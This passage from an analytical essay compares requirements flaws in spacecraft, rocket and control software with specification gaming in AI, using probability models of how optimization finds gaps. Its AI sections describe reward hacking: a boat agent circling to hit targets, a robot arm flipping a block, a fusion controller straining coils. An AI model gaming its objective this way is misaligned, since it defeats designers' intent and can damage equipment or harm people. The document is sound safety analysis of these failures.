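# Optimization Pressure and the Difference Between Requirements Failures and Specification Gaming

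## What are a requirements flaw and a gamed specification?

In software engineering, a requirements flaw is a missing, wrong or ambiguous statement of what a system must do. Unlike a coding error, it can cause an accident even when the program does exactly what its developers asked for. Specification gaming, a term from AI research, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. In both cases the machine does what people asked, and people asked for the wrong thing. A common argument in AI safety is that the two still differ because training an AI system is usually a search for high scores, and that search can find mistakes in the objective that ordinary software would encounter only by chance.

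### The basic terms

A *requirement* is a statement of what a system must achieve or avoid in the world. The world here means the system's environment, which Zave, a computer scientist who developed an influential account of requirements with Michael Jackson in the 1990s, writes "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". For example, the requirement that a Mars lander reach the ground in one piece can be stated without mentioning its sensors or software.

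A *specification* is the written or coded statement that people build a system to, or score it by. It can be a requirements document, a suite of tests, or a reward function, which is the rule that gives a learning system its points. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on Zave and Jackson's work, separates the environment (the part of the real world that matters to the project) from the machine that engineers will build and connect to it. Requirements are about the environment. A specification is about the machine, so something has to link the two, and the link is a set of facts about how the world behaves. Write S for the specification, D for those facts and R for the requirement. The specification is good enough when

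S and D together imply R.

A team can therefore fail without making any programming mistake. The machine satisfies S, but R fails because the team was wrong about D.

A *gap* is a set of behaviours that a specification accepts or rewards but its authors would reject. Gaps are common, and many are harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic AI risk, argues that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe; the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system.

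In AI, a *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for what people want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes machine learning on three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes for the system to learn from, and what the system then does. An *optimizer* is any process that compares candidate behaviours or designs by a score and keeps the higher-scoring ones. The process that trains a game-playing program is an optimizer, and so is an engineer who tries forty wing shapes and keeps the one with the least drag. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly an optimizer selects by score.

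### Three places where the fault can lie

When software does harm, the code may violate its specification, the specification may violate the requirement, or nobody may have written the requirement down. In *Modeling Missing Requirements*, Wayne makes nearly the same distinction between implementation, specification and requirement errors, and remarks that most writing on software correctness deals with implementation errors.

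The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that vanished in December 1999, carried an example of a plain design and coding fault. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists several weaknesses in the craft. One of them sat in a timer whose job was to switch the lander to its backup receiver if no command arrived for a set period. After landing, the countdown could start only once a command had come in. If the main receiver had died on the way down, no command could come in, and the timer would never make the switch. The requirements for this timer, JPL found, were much like those on other planetary missions. The program simply did not deliver what they called for. (It probably had nothing to do with the loss.)

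Wayne illustrates an unwritten requirement with a programming exercise about an inn's stockroom. In the exercise, aged brie gains quality as it gets older, and goods past their sell-by date lose quality twice as fast. Wayne put the combinations of conditions in a table and found that the rules don't specify what happens to brie past its sell-by date. He thought of several possible answers, none of which seemed silly to him: the quality goes up by one, goes down by two, stays the same, goes up by two, or the client wants something else for old cheese. A programmer has to pick one, and no test against the written rules can show that the choice was wrong.

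Real accidents can be hard to classify this way. The Mars Climate Orbiter, lost ten weeks before the lander, entered the atmosphere too low because a ground program supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric. The official investigation treated this as a coding failure. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* recounts a claim by the journalist James Oberg that JPL had never specified the units, which would make the specification at fault. The developers said that the interface document did call for metric units, but that the conversion factor was buried, without a comment, in an equation they had inherited from an earlier mission.

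### The Mars Polar Lander

The lander very probably failed mainly because of a flaw in its specification. Its three legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the craft was still on its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because a lander with its engines still firing could tip over. It therefore read every sensor 100 times a second and counted two consecutive touchdown readings from any one leg as a landing. It could act on those readings only after the radar reported that the craft had descended to 40 metres.

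The legs jolted the sensors as they unfolded, producing a false touchdown signal. In tests the signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to give two readings in a row. The software then stored "touchdown" for that leg and never cleared the value. At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was stuck on, but the false signal had long since ended, so the sensor passed the check. Every condition for cutting the engines was now met, and on this account the lander fell the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. A single line of code resetting the stored value would have prevented the crash, and the engineers on the next lander in the programme added that line.

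The line was missing because engineers carried all the system-level requirements on touchdown sensing over into the software specification except one clause. That clause barred the software from using the touchdown sensors until 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. Its purpose was to guard against failed sensors and stray signals, though neither appeared in its wording. The programmers and testers worked from the software specification, which required the software to register a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor, and the code did precisely that. JPL calls the result a software error, which it was under the system requirements, but it is much harder to call it that under the specification the programmers had. The false signal appeared in neither document, so the lander also had an unwritten requirement underlying its faulty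 specification.

JPL writes that the false signal "was understood", but also that the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. Both are possible in a project of that size. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the signal. Two weeks later the software team walked through the touchdown code without considering it, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not in the room. A test of the whole system in 1998 might have exposed the problem, but someone had wired the sensors wrongly, and technicians fixed the wiring without repeating the leg deployment. Shortly before the landing, a safety team listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways to lose the mission, but accepted the contractor's description of the software as reassurance. The flaw was discovered during a test on the next lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised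 to see the engines shut down anyway.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so no one can confirm this account from flight data. JPL found "compelling evidence" for the early shutdown but rated six other failure modes as plausible. The best support comes from two later tests that deployed a sister craft's legs in Mars-like cold and near-vacuum. Each test produced at least one false signal that would have stopped the engines. The case is typical, since Leveson traces almost all software-related aerospace accidents to flawed requirements and misunderstandings about what the software should do.

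### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an experiment with CoastRunners, a video game in which the player races a motorboat. OpenAI was using games to test reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. This kind of training is an optimizer in the sense given above.

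Most people take the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

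*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's own account, the points were just the game's score. The difference matters a little for where the mistake lay, because in OpenAI's account the researchers adopted an existing score and believed something false about it, rather than writing a bad reward function themselves.

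Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute it to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. When the specification is a reward or an evaluation score, it is usually called reward hacking. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also traces gaming to a flawed specification and calls it very common. It distinguishes gaming from goal misgeneralization, in which the training is consistent with several goals and the system learns an unwanted one. The boat is a case of gaming because circling earned more of what the training rewarded.

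### What the two cases share, and where they part

The two failures are similar in terms of S, D and R. The lander's specification would have worked if the sensors had fired only on touchdown, and the score OpenAI adopted would have worked if racing had been the only way to score highly. In both cases, the machine satisfied S, the belief about D was false, and R failed. Neither failure requires a malfunction or anything like a motive. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, says that reward hacking in general requires no deception or intent to evade evaluation.

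The two cases differ in how each machine came to be in its gap. The lander ran through a fixed sequence in which it extended its legs, waited, opened the gate at 40 metres and checked the stored values. No process ever compared an early shutdown with a late one and selected the early one. Whether the gap did any damage depended on how long the sensors jolted and, for signals of between 10 and 20 milliseconds, on when the samples fell. The lander met its gap by chance only in the sense that the odds of meeting it did not depend on any reward for being there. Meeting it was still likely, because every landing includes a leg deployment and most of the deployment tests gave signals long enough to stop the engines.

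The reward fully explains the boat's behavior. Circling in a lagoon is one of a vast number of ways to steer, and a person listing the likely ones would probably not have thought of it. Training produced it because it scored well. If the game's designers had made those three targets nearly worthless, the lagoon would still be on the map and circling would still satisfy the specification, but a well-trained agent would have no reason to go there. No such adjustment exists for the lander, because its software was not optimizing a score.

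One boat in one game is weak evidence for a general claim. OpenAI's post does not compare agents trained for longer and shorter times, so it cannot show that more search produced more circling. Krakovna and colleagues predict what such a comparison would find, though they offer an argument rather than measurements. They argue that if the specification contains even a slight mistake, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted.

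The repairs may differ too. One line of code closed the lander's gap. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Each condition rules out some behaviours, but the designers still can't tell from it which of the remaining behaviours will score highest.

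The claim under examination is that optimization makes a system likely to end up in gaps that would otherwise be only possible hazards. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* grants that gaps in requirements long predate AI agents and says what is new: "systematic search exploits omissions". This raises two questions, which could have different answers. The first is whether search causes specification gaming, so that the same flawed specification would have done little harm under weaker selection by score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* tests for a dangerous specification in a similar way, by asking whether optimizing the stated criterion can select behaviour that violates the requirements. Part of the answer is mathematical and part has to come from experiments. The second question is whether search, if it is the cause, changes what better specification can achieve. The lander's engineers could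 in principle have listed the events of a landing and checked their software against each one, and gaps outside that list would hardly have mattered. An optimizer may settle on the very behaviour that nobody listed, so a specification good enough for ordinary software could be far from adequate for a system trained to score well on it.

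## How do requirements gaps cause accidents in ordinary software, and can they be closed?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, traced almost all software-related aerospace accidents to flawed requirements. Her paper *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* states that software-related accidents almost never come from software failing to satisfy its specification. In one of her examples, a weapons management system kept an aircraft level by balancing the release of bombs and empty fuel tanks. It continued to do this when the plane was upside down, so a bomb or tank dented the wing and rolled off. In another, a test pilot on the runway commanded an F-16 to raise its landing gear, and the computer raised it because the software had no check for weight on the wheels.

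Leveson's definition of a requirements flaw covers missing requirements, wrong requirements, and unsafe software behavior that goes beyond the requirements. The last category is broad, because an ordinary programming error can also make software do something nobody specified. A count of requirements flaws that uses her definition will therefore be higher than one based only on whether the program did what the requirements document said.

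### What the counts show

Leveson cites data from a study by Robyn Lutz of JPL, who examined 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of Lutz's 1993 paper with the same title, describes her method as asking "why" three times. She looked for the fault in the program, then the human mistake behind it, and then what in the project's way of working had made that mistake likely.

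The most common safety-related error was software that did not follow its functional requirements, which accounted for 52 percent of these errors on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo. Those figures alone seem to count against Leveson, but Lutz traced most of the faults to people who had failed to recognise or understand a requirement, and missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those cases. Interface faults between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers.

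Lutz's figures support the view that dangerous errors tend to start with requirements. They give much weaker support to the view that dangerous software usually does what its specification says, since about half of these errors were departures from the requirements. The errors were all found before launch, and none caused an accident. Errors that survive testing probably come from flawed requirements more often, because testers normally compare a program with its specification, which doesn't reveal what the specification omits, but Lutz's figures can't confirm this.

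*Out of Control*, a review by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, bears more directly on Leveson's claim. It covers 34 actual incidents, all involving control systems. It places the primary cause in the specification in 44 percent of them, in design and implementation in 15 percent, and in changes made after the system entered service in 21 percent. Specification is the largest category, but 44 percent is far from "almost all", the sample is small, and not all the faults were in software.

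Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a more recent count from NASA, categorizes 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting them. The software produced wrong output rather than stopping in 85 percent of the incidents. Reviewers judged that additional code would have averted the problem in 40 percent. Only 16 percent were programming errors in the traditional sense.

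The 40 percent figure is only a rough count of missing requirements, because the reviewers were judging in hindsight. Prokop doubts that anyone in practice writes requirements detailed enough to have prevented many of these incidents. Her example is the F-22 fighter's first deployment in 2007, when the aircraft had a problem at the international date line. Somebody could have written a requirement that calculations shall consider crossing the date line, but a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem. The figure would also miss a requirement that was present but wrong. Prokop left root causes to further study, and remarked that one could argue the software performed exactly as programmed in all 55 cases.

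In all of the counts, plain programming mistakes account for a minority of incidents. The claim of "almost all" is stronger than any of the counts support and rests mainly on Leveson's own reading of accident reports. Even among the five spacecraft losses she studied, she allows a possible exception for a Milstar military satellite, which a mistyped constant left in a useless orbit.

### Ariane 5

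Even a well-documented accident can be hard to classify. Prokop lists the loss of the first Ariane 5 as a programming error, while Leveson regards it as an accident in which every component met its specified requirements.

The Ariane 5, a European rocket, exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, one as a backup, which worked out the rocket's position and orientation from its motion. Both ran software from the Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch, and its results were meaningful only before liftoff. The Ariane 4's engineers had let it run for 40 seconds after liftoff so that, if the countdown was held late, they could restart it and still use a short launch window. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. The Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and could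 not use the feature, but its developers kept it for commonality with the Ariane 4.

The alignment function converted a value that depended on horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, and engineers had not protected the conversion against values too large to fit. Easterbrook (2005) gives two reasons in lecture notes on the failure. The engineers wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, and their analysis had correctly shown that an overflow was physically impossible on the Ariane 4.

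The Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. Thirty seconds after liftoff, the value no longer fitted, and the conversion raised an error that nothing in the software handled. The unit then shut itself down, as its designers had intended. They had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is sensible. But the backup was running the same software on the same input, so it shut down too. The main computer interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and, by Easterbrook's timeline, began to disintegrate about two seconds later.

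In the notation of the previous section, S stayed the same and D changed. The specification implied the requirement when combined with the facts about an Ariane 4 flight, but not when combined with the facts about an Ariane 5 flight. Reviewers had little chance of noticing this on paper because the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements and specifications. Leveson calls this decision very strange, and the official inquiry gave no reason for it. The developers also believed that a complete test of the integrated system was impossible.

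Leveson's label explains more than Prokop's, though Prokop's is defensible because a simple range check would have saved the rocket, and the programming language made such checks easy to write. The same unprotected conversion had run on the Ariane 4, where it could not overflow, and the engineers had deliberately omitted the protection after a correct analysis. The mistake was to reuse the conclusion of that analysis for the Ariane 5 without carrying over the fact it depended on.

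### When software meets a gap

A system's operational profile is the range of situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. The Ariane 4's profile included no velocities above the conversion's limit, so the gap in the code was harmless until the code was reused on the Ariane 5, which would exceed that limit on every normal launch.

A more gradual change of this sort led to the deaths of 28 soldiers in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, recounts that a timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch. They had not treated it as a priority because they expected operators to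 restart the computer before it had run for long, but the operators ran it for long periods without a restart.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer did as instructed. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the atmosphere.

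For this to happen, a fault had to fall within a short interval at the start of a batch. Call the probability of that p for each batch. If p is constant and the batches are independent, the chance of at least one such accident in n batches is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to np as long as np is small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is one in 10,000. After 100 batches the chance of an accident is about 1 percent, and after 10,000 batches it is about 63 percent. A company running ten such reactors would get there ten times sooner. A long safe record is therefore consistent with a dangerous gap, and a product with many users will meet gaps that a prototype never did.

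The model assumes that p is constant. But p rose from zero to nearly one when Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's code unchanged, and no number of Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the danger. Users can also change p by changing their habits, as at Dhahran, and organisations under cost pressure tend to drift towards conditions that the software's designers had ruled out.

It also assumes that the conditions for an accident coincide only by luck, but they often have a common cause. Leveson mentions an F-18 that crashed after a mechanical failure made inputs reach the computer faster than its software could handle them. The same failure that put the aircraft in trouble also exposed the gap in its software's requirements. Backups can also fail together. In an experiment that Prokop cites, researchers had several programs written from one specification, and more than one version failed on the same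 case substantially more often than would be expected if the failures were independent.

### Finding gaps before they matter

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. Engineers list the system states that could lead to an accident, ask how the system might get into each one, even when every part is working properly, and turn the answers into constraints on the design. For the reactor, Leveson's constraint is that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow. In the software, this becomes a rule that the water valve always opens before the catalyst valve. Engineers don't have to foresee a gearbox alarm, because a constraint on a dangerous state covers every route into it.

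A constraint still has to specify the right states. Taken literally, the constraint on the reactor isn't quite enough, because some water was flowing on the day of the accident, but too little. The constraint would need to specify a minimum flow rate.

Other methods check the requirements themselves for holes. Leveson and her colleagues drew up completeness criteria for control software, many of which can be checked almost mechanically. Suppose the software's response in a given state depends on which of several conditions holds. The requirements for that state are complete if at least one of the conditions always holds, and free of conflict if no two can hold at once. Other criteria cover timing, such as what the software should do if an expected input never arrives or if inputs come faster than planned. A check on the assumed input rate might have exposed the F-18's problem. Three years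 before the Ariane 5 first flew, Lutz published similar recommendations, calling for "defensive design" requirements that would cover input checks, behaviour under unexpected conditions and protection against overflow.

Such criteria apply only to conditions that someone has already named. The inn's stockroom table in the previous section exposed a missing rule because it already included the type of goods and the sell-by date. The Mars Polar Lander's software would have passed a check for undefined responses, because it had a definite response to two touchdown readings in a row. Its software requirements didn't mention that the legs could produce false touchdown readings as they deployed.

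Engineers can also rewrite requirements in a more formal language, anything from structured sentences to mathematical logic. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, accept that numerous case studies show that this finds errors, but point out that nobody has established why. The cause might be the added precision, the act of rewriting in any form, the skill of the people who do it, the hours they spend or the tools they use. Habli and Rae propose an experiment that would vary each of these separately, but report no results from one. The difference matters to a project with a fixed budget because, if effort alone explains the benefit, a cheaper kind of review might find as many errors. Case studies of this type also can't measure how many errors remain.

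The remaining way to discover missing requirements is to use the system. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that for complicated embedded systems such as spacecraft, engineers go on discovering requirements into deployment and beyond. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a separate study of seven spacecraft, they examined changes that engineers made to the requirements for onboard software after launch, in response to anomalies in flight. This feedback works only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. *Machine Failing* blames military procurement for collecting operators' comments late in development, when changing the design is difficult and expensive. Learning from use is also dangerous when the first anomaly can kill people. Leveson notes that the old aviation practice of flying,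 fixing and flying again works well for designs that change slowly and less well for new ones.

### What testing cannot show

Testers don't need to know in advance where a requirements gap is, but finding it may take more testing than they can do. Leveson's model of the logic in TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on virtually all US commercial aircraft, has about 10⁴⁰ states, and testers can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

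Testers can instead sample from the operational profile and estimate how often the system fails. This works when failures are moderately rare, but in safety-critical systems they often have to be extremely rare. In civil aviation, a common target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that λ is below one in a billion, testers need about three billion failure-free hours. That is roughly 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

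Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in 1993 that testing cannot feasibly establish failure rates this low. They also thought that combining several independently written programs would not solve the problem, because no practical experiment can show that the programs fail independently enough. A program may well be that reliable even if no one can prove it by running it.

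The calculation also overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that test conditions match those of real use. The Ariane 4's flights were a long and successful test of the alignment software, but under the wrong profile for the Ariane 5. Leveson writes that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. This is slightly too strong, since past use provides some evidence about whatever the two environments have in common. But a team reusing software has to find out what that is, and the Ariane 5 team did not.

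### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's response is to stop relying on the requirements document alone. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a constraint on the system's behaviour is not adequately enforced, whether or not any component has failed. Software can enforce constraints, but so can operators, managers and regulators, who each set constraints for the level below and need feedback on whether those constraints are holding.

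A controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way of affecting the system, a model of how the system works and a way of observing its state. Accidents often follow when the controller's model doesn't match the system's actual state. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to close and their panel indicated that it had, but it was still open. In Leveson's account, the designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had been applied to the valve, not that the valve had moved.

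As part of the same model, Leveson wants engineers to write down the assumptions behind a safety analysis, pass them on to whoever operates the system, and check during operation that they still hold. If the Ariane 4's engineers had passed on the alignment software with a note that it was safe only below a certain horizontal velocity, a comparison with the Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the problem before launch. Checking assumptions is easier than foreseeing every way the software could go wrong, because people only need to notice when conditions differ from those they analysed. However, engineers can't write down or check assumptions they don't realise they are making.

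Leveson includes this feedback because she does not expect the requirements to be complete. In her view, many modern systems have more interactions than their designers can plan for, understand or guard against, and the systems keep changing after delivery. So better specification can be enough for ordinary software, but only in a limited sense. A specification can be complete for an assumed environment, as the alignment software's was for the Ariane 4, and engineers can make the remaining risk small as long as that environment holds. They usually can't prove how small the risk is, and they have to keep monitoring the environment for changes.

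Patches to ordinary software also tend to last. A range check on the Ariane 5's conversion would have closed that requirements gap permanently without making the software more likely to run into another.

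## What does a search for high scores do to a gap in the specification?

Ordinary software runs into a gap in its specification as often as the conditions that expose the gap arise in use, regardless of the score the gap would receive. An optimizer selects by score, so it can favor a high-scoring gap even if those conditions are rare in ordinary use. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be.

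### A gap of one in a million

Suppose that before any selection by score, a system's behaviour follows a base distribution in which it falls into a particular gap with probability p, here one in a million per use. Honest behaviour is everything outside the gap. Suppose also that every behaviour in the gap scores higher than every honest one.

Without selection, the chance of meeting the gap at least once in 1,000 uses is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Now let the system generate n candidates for each use, score them all and act on the best. This procedure is best-of-n sampling. The system ends up in the gap whenever at least one candidate falls there, so the chance for each use is

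1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a million candidates, that is about 63 percent. Over 1,000 uses, the system would act in the gap about 632 times, while the unselected system would probably not do so at all.

The formula is the same as for the chemical reactor, except that n now counts candidates instead of batches. A million unselected uses would also have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that exploits the gap. But when they did, there would typically be only one or two among nearly a million legitimate uses, whereas best-of-n discards the legitimate candidates and keeps one that exploits the gap.

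Selection also makes ordinary testing less informative. After 1,000 clean runs without selection, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 0.3 percent. If p were at that limit, a system that took the best of 1,000 candidates would land in the gap 95 percent of the time.

Two of the assumptions matter a lot. The first is that candidates are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This usually understates how powerful search is, because most training builds on earlier successes. The second is that exploiting the gap scores higher than anything else, which often overstates the danger of search.

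### Gaps that score badly

Suppose instead that every behaviour in the gap scores lower than every honest one. The system ends up in the gap only if all n candidates fall there, which has probability pⁿ. With two candidates, that is one in a trillion. Selecting by score therefore makes a developer much safer from this kind of gap.

Most gaps presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let u be the fraction of honest behaviour that scores below the gap. For the gap to win, one candidate has to fall in it and the other n − 1 have to score lower, so as long as np is small the chance is roughly

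n p uⁿ⁻¹.

The table gives the expected number of uses, out of every million, that fall in a gap with p equal to one in a million.

| Candidates compared | Gap beats all honest behaviour | Gap beats 99 percent of it | Gap beats none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 632,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

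If exploiting a gap scores higher than 99 percent of honest behaviour, a search over 100 candidates is 37 times more likely to select the exploit than a single draw is. With 1,000 candidates, the exploit is almost never selected, because some honest candidate nearly always scores higher. Search therefore exposes high-scoring gaps, but a very strong search exposes only those with the highest scores.

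Because of a gap in its specification, the Mars Polar Lander's software could shut the engine down early in response to a false signal from the legs. If engineers had tuned the software by scoring simulated descents that included this signal, early shutdowns would have scored near the bottom and selection would have removed them.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Counting candidates works for best-of-n, but many optimizers don't draw candidates from a fixed distribution. A more general measure is how far the optimized behaviour has moved from the base distribution. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each behaviour x, take the logarithm of how many times more likely x has become, then average over what the optimized system actually does:

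D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/B(x)),

where B is the base distribution and P the optimized one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. If a fraction r of behaviours score below a given one, best-of-n makes that behaviour more likely by a factor of n rⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average log of this factor over the selected behaviours. Their average ln r is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n when no scores tie. Ties can only lower it. The divergence is therefore at most 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 candidates and 12.8 for the best of a million.

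Making an event of base probability p certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the base distribution. The distribution that achieves this minimum rules out everything else and leaves the proportions within the event unchanged, so each remaining probability is multiplied by 1/p. For the one-in-a-million gap, the minimum is 13.8 nats, slightly more than the upper limit for the best of a million samples.

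However, the risk can be large even when the divergence is small. With a divergence of one nat, an optimizer that targeted only this gap could raise the probability of exploiting it from one in a million to about 9.5 percent. Best-of-6 has almost the same divergence, 0.96 nats, but raises that probability only to six in a million. The divergence is an average over everything the system does, so it can stay low while one rare behaviour becomes much more common.

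### Taking a good option instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an optimizer called a *quantilizer* that limits the increase in each behaviour's probability separately. She presented it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them.

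Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If the score omits some harm, measured as a number that is never negative, the expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q. That factor is at most 10 when choosing from the top 10 percent and at most 100 when choosing from the top 1 percent. This safety guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know what the omitted harm is or where the gap lies.

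In the example, a quantilizer with q at 10 percent enters the gap 10 times in a million uses, so its chance of entering it at least once in 1,000 uses is about 1 percent. With q at 1 percent, it enters the gap 100 times in a million uses, and the chance over 1,000 uses is about 9.5 percent. With q at one in a million, the top fraction contains only the gap, so the quantilizer enters it every time.

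Best-of-n has a similar limit, since n candidates can make any behaviour at most n times as likely. But Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that satisfy her limit on cost, so a quantilizer with q equal to 1/n achieves an expected score at least as high as that of best-of-n.

The guarantee has conditions. *when to use quantilization* describes Taylor's original setting as one where whatever the reward leaves out can only make things worse. It also gives the intuition for trusting the base distribution, which is that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the base distribution is already dangerous, multiplying its expected cost by 10 may be unacceptable.

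MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One danger is that the limits multiply across successive choices. Suppose the gap lies at the end of six steps, each with a base probability of one in ten, and that each step is exactly the top-scoring tenth of the options available at that point. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans and picks from the top 10 percent enters the gap only 10 times in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent at each step enters it every time.

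Quantilizing also reduces performance, because a quantilizer gives up excellent but unusual plans along with the bad ones. The closer it stays to the base distribution, the more of these excellent plans it loses.

### Variables left out of the objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has offered a general reason why exploiting a gap in the specification would score well. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

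Suppose a delivery firm divides 100 hours of staff time between x hours of driving and y hours of safety checks. If its scheduling program scores a plan by √x, the highest-scoring plan has no safety checks. Each extra hour of driving adds less than the one before, but it still raises the score. Adding the checks to the score with too small a weight barely helps. If the score is √x + w√y, the highest-scoring plan sets y equal to w²x, so a weight of 0.1 results in about one hour of checks.

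The argument depends on the omitted variable trading off against the score. A variable that has no effect on the score stays roughly where the base distribution leaves it. Moving the variable further must also keep raising the score all the way to the extreme. If cutting safety checks below 20 hours caused enough breakdowns to slow deliveries, the program would stop near 20, even though its score didn't include safety. Finally, the optimizer must be able to reach the extreme and strong enough to pursue small gains along the way. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal version of the same intuition, in which leaving out some human preferences can be catastrophic when the system uses its resources optimally.

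*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a real machine. The paper catalogues 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them newly documented and told first-hand. Because the anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, they can show that something happens but not how often.

Researchers trained a controller to hold a plasma steady in a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the plasma physicists had not thought possible. It did this by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists knew this was a bad idea, but the controller had no information about this. They asked the researchers not to use the strategy again, and the researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

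Strain fits Russell's description of an omitted variable that trades off against the score. Because the account gives no figure for strain, it is better evidence that optimization pushes such variables in a harmful direction than that it pushes them to an extreme.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal.

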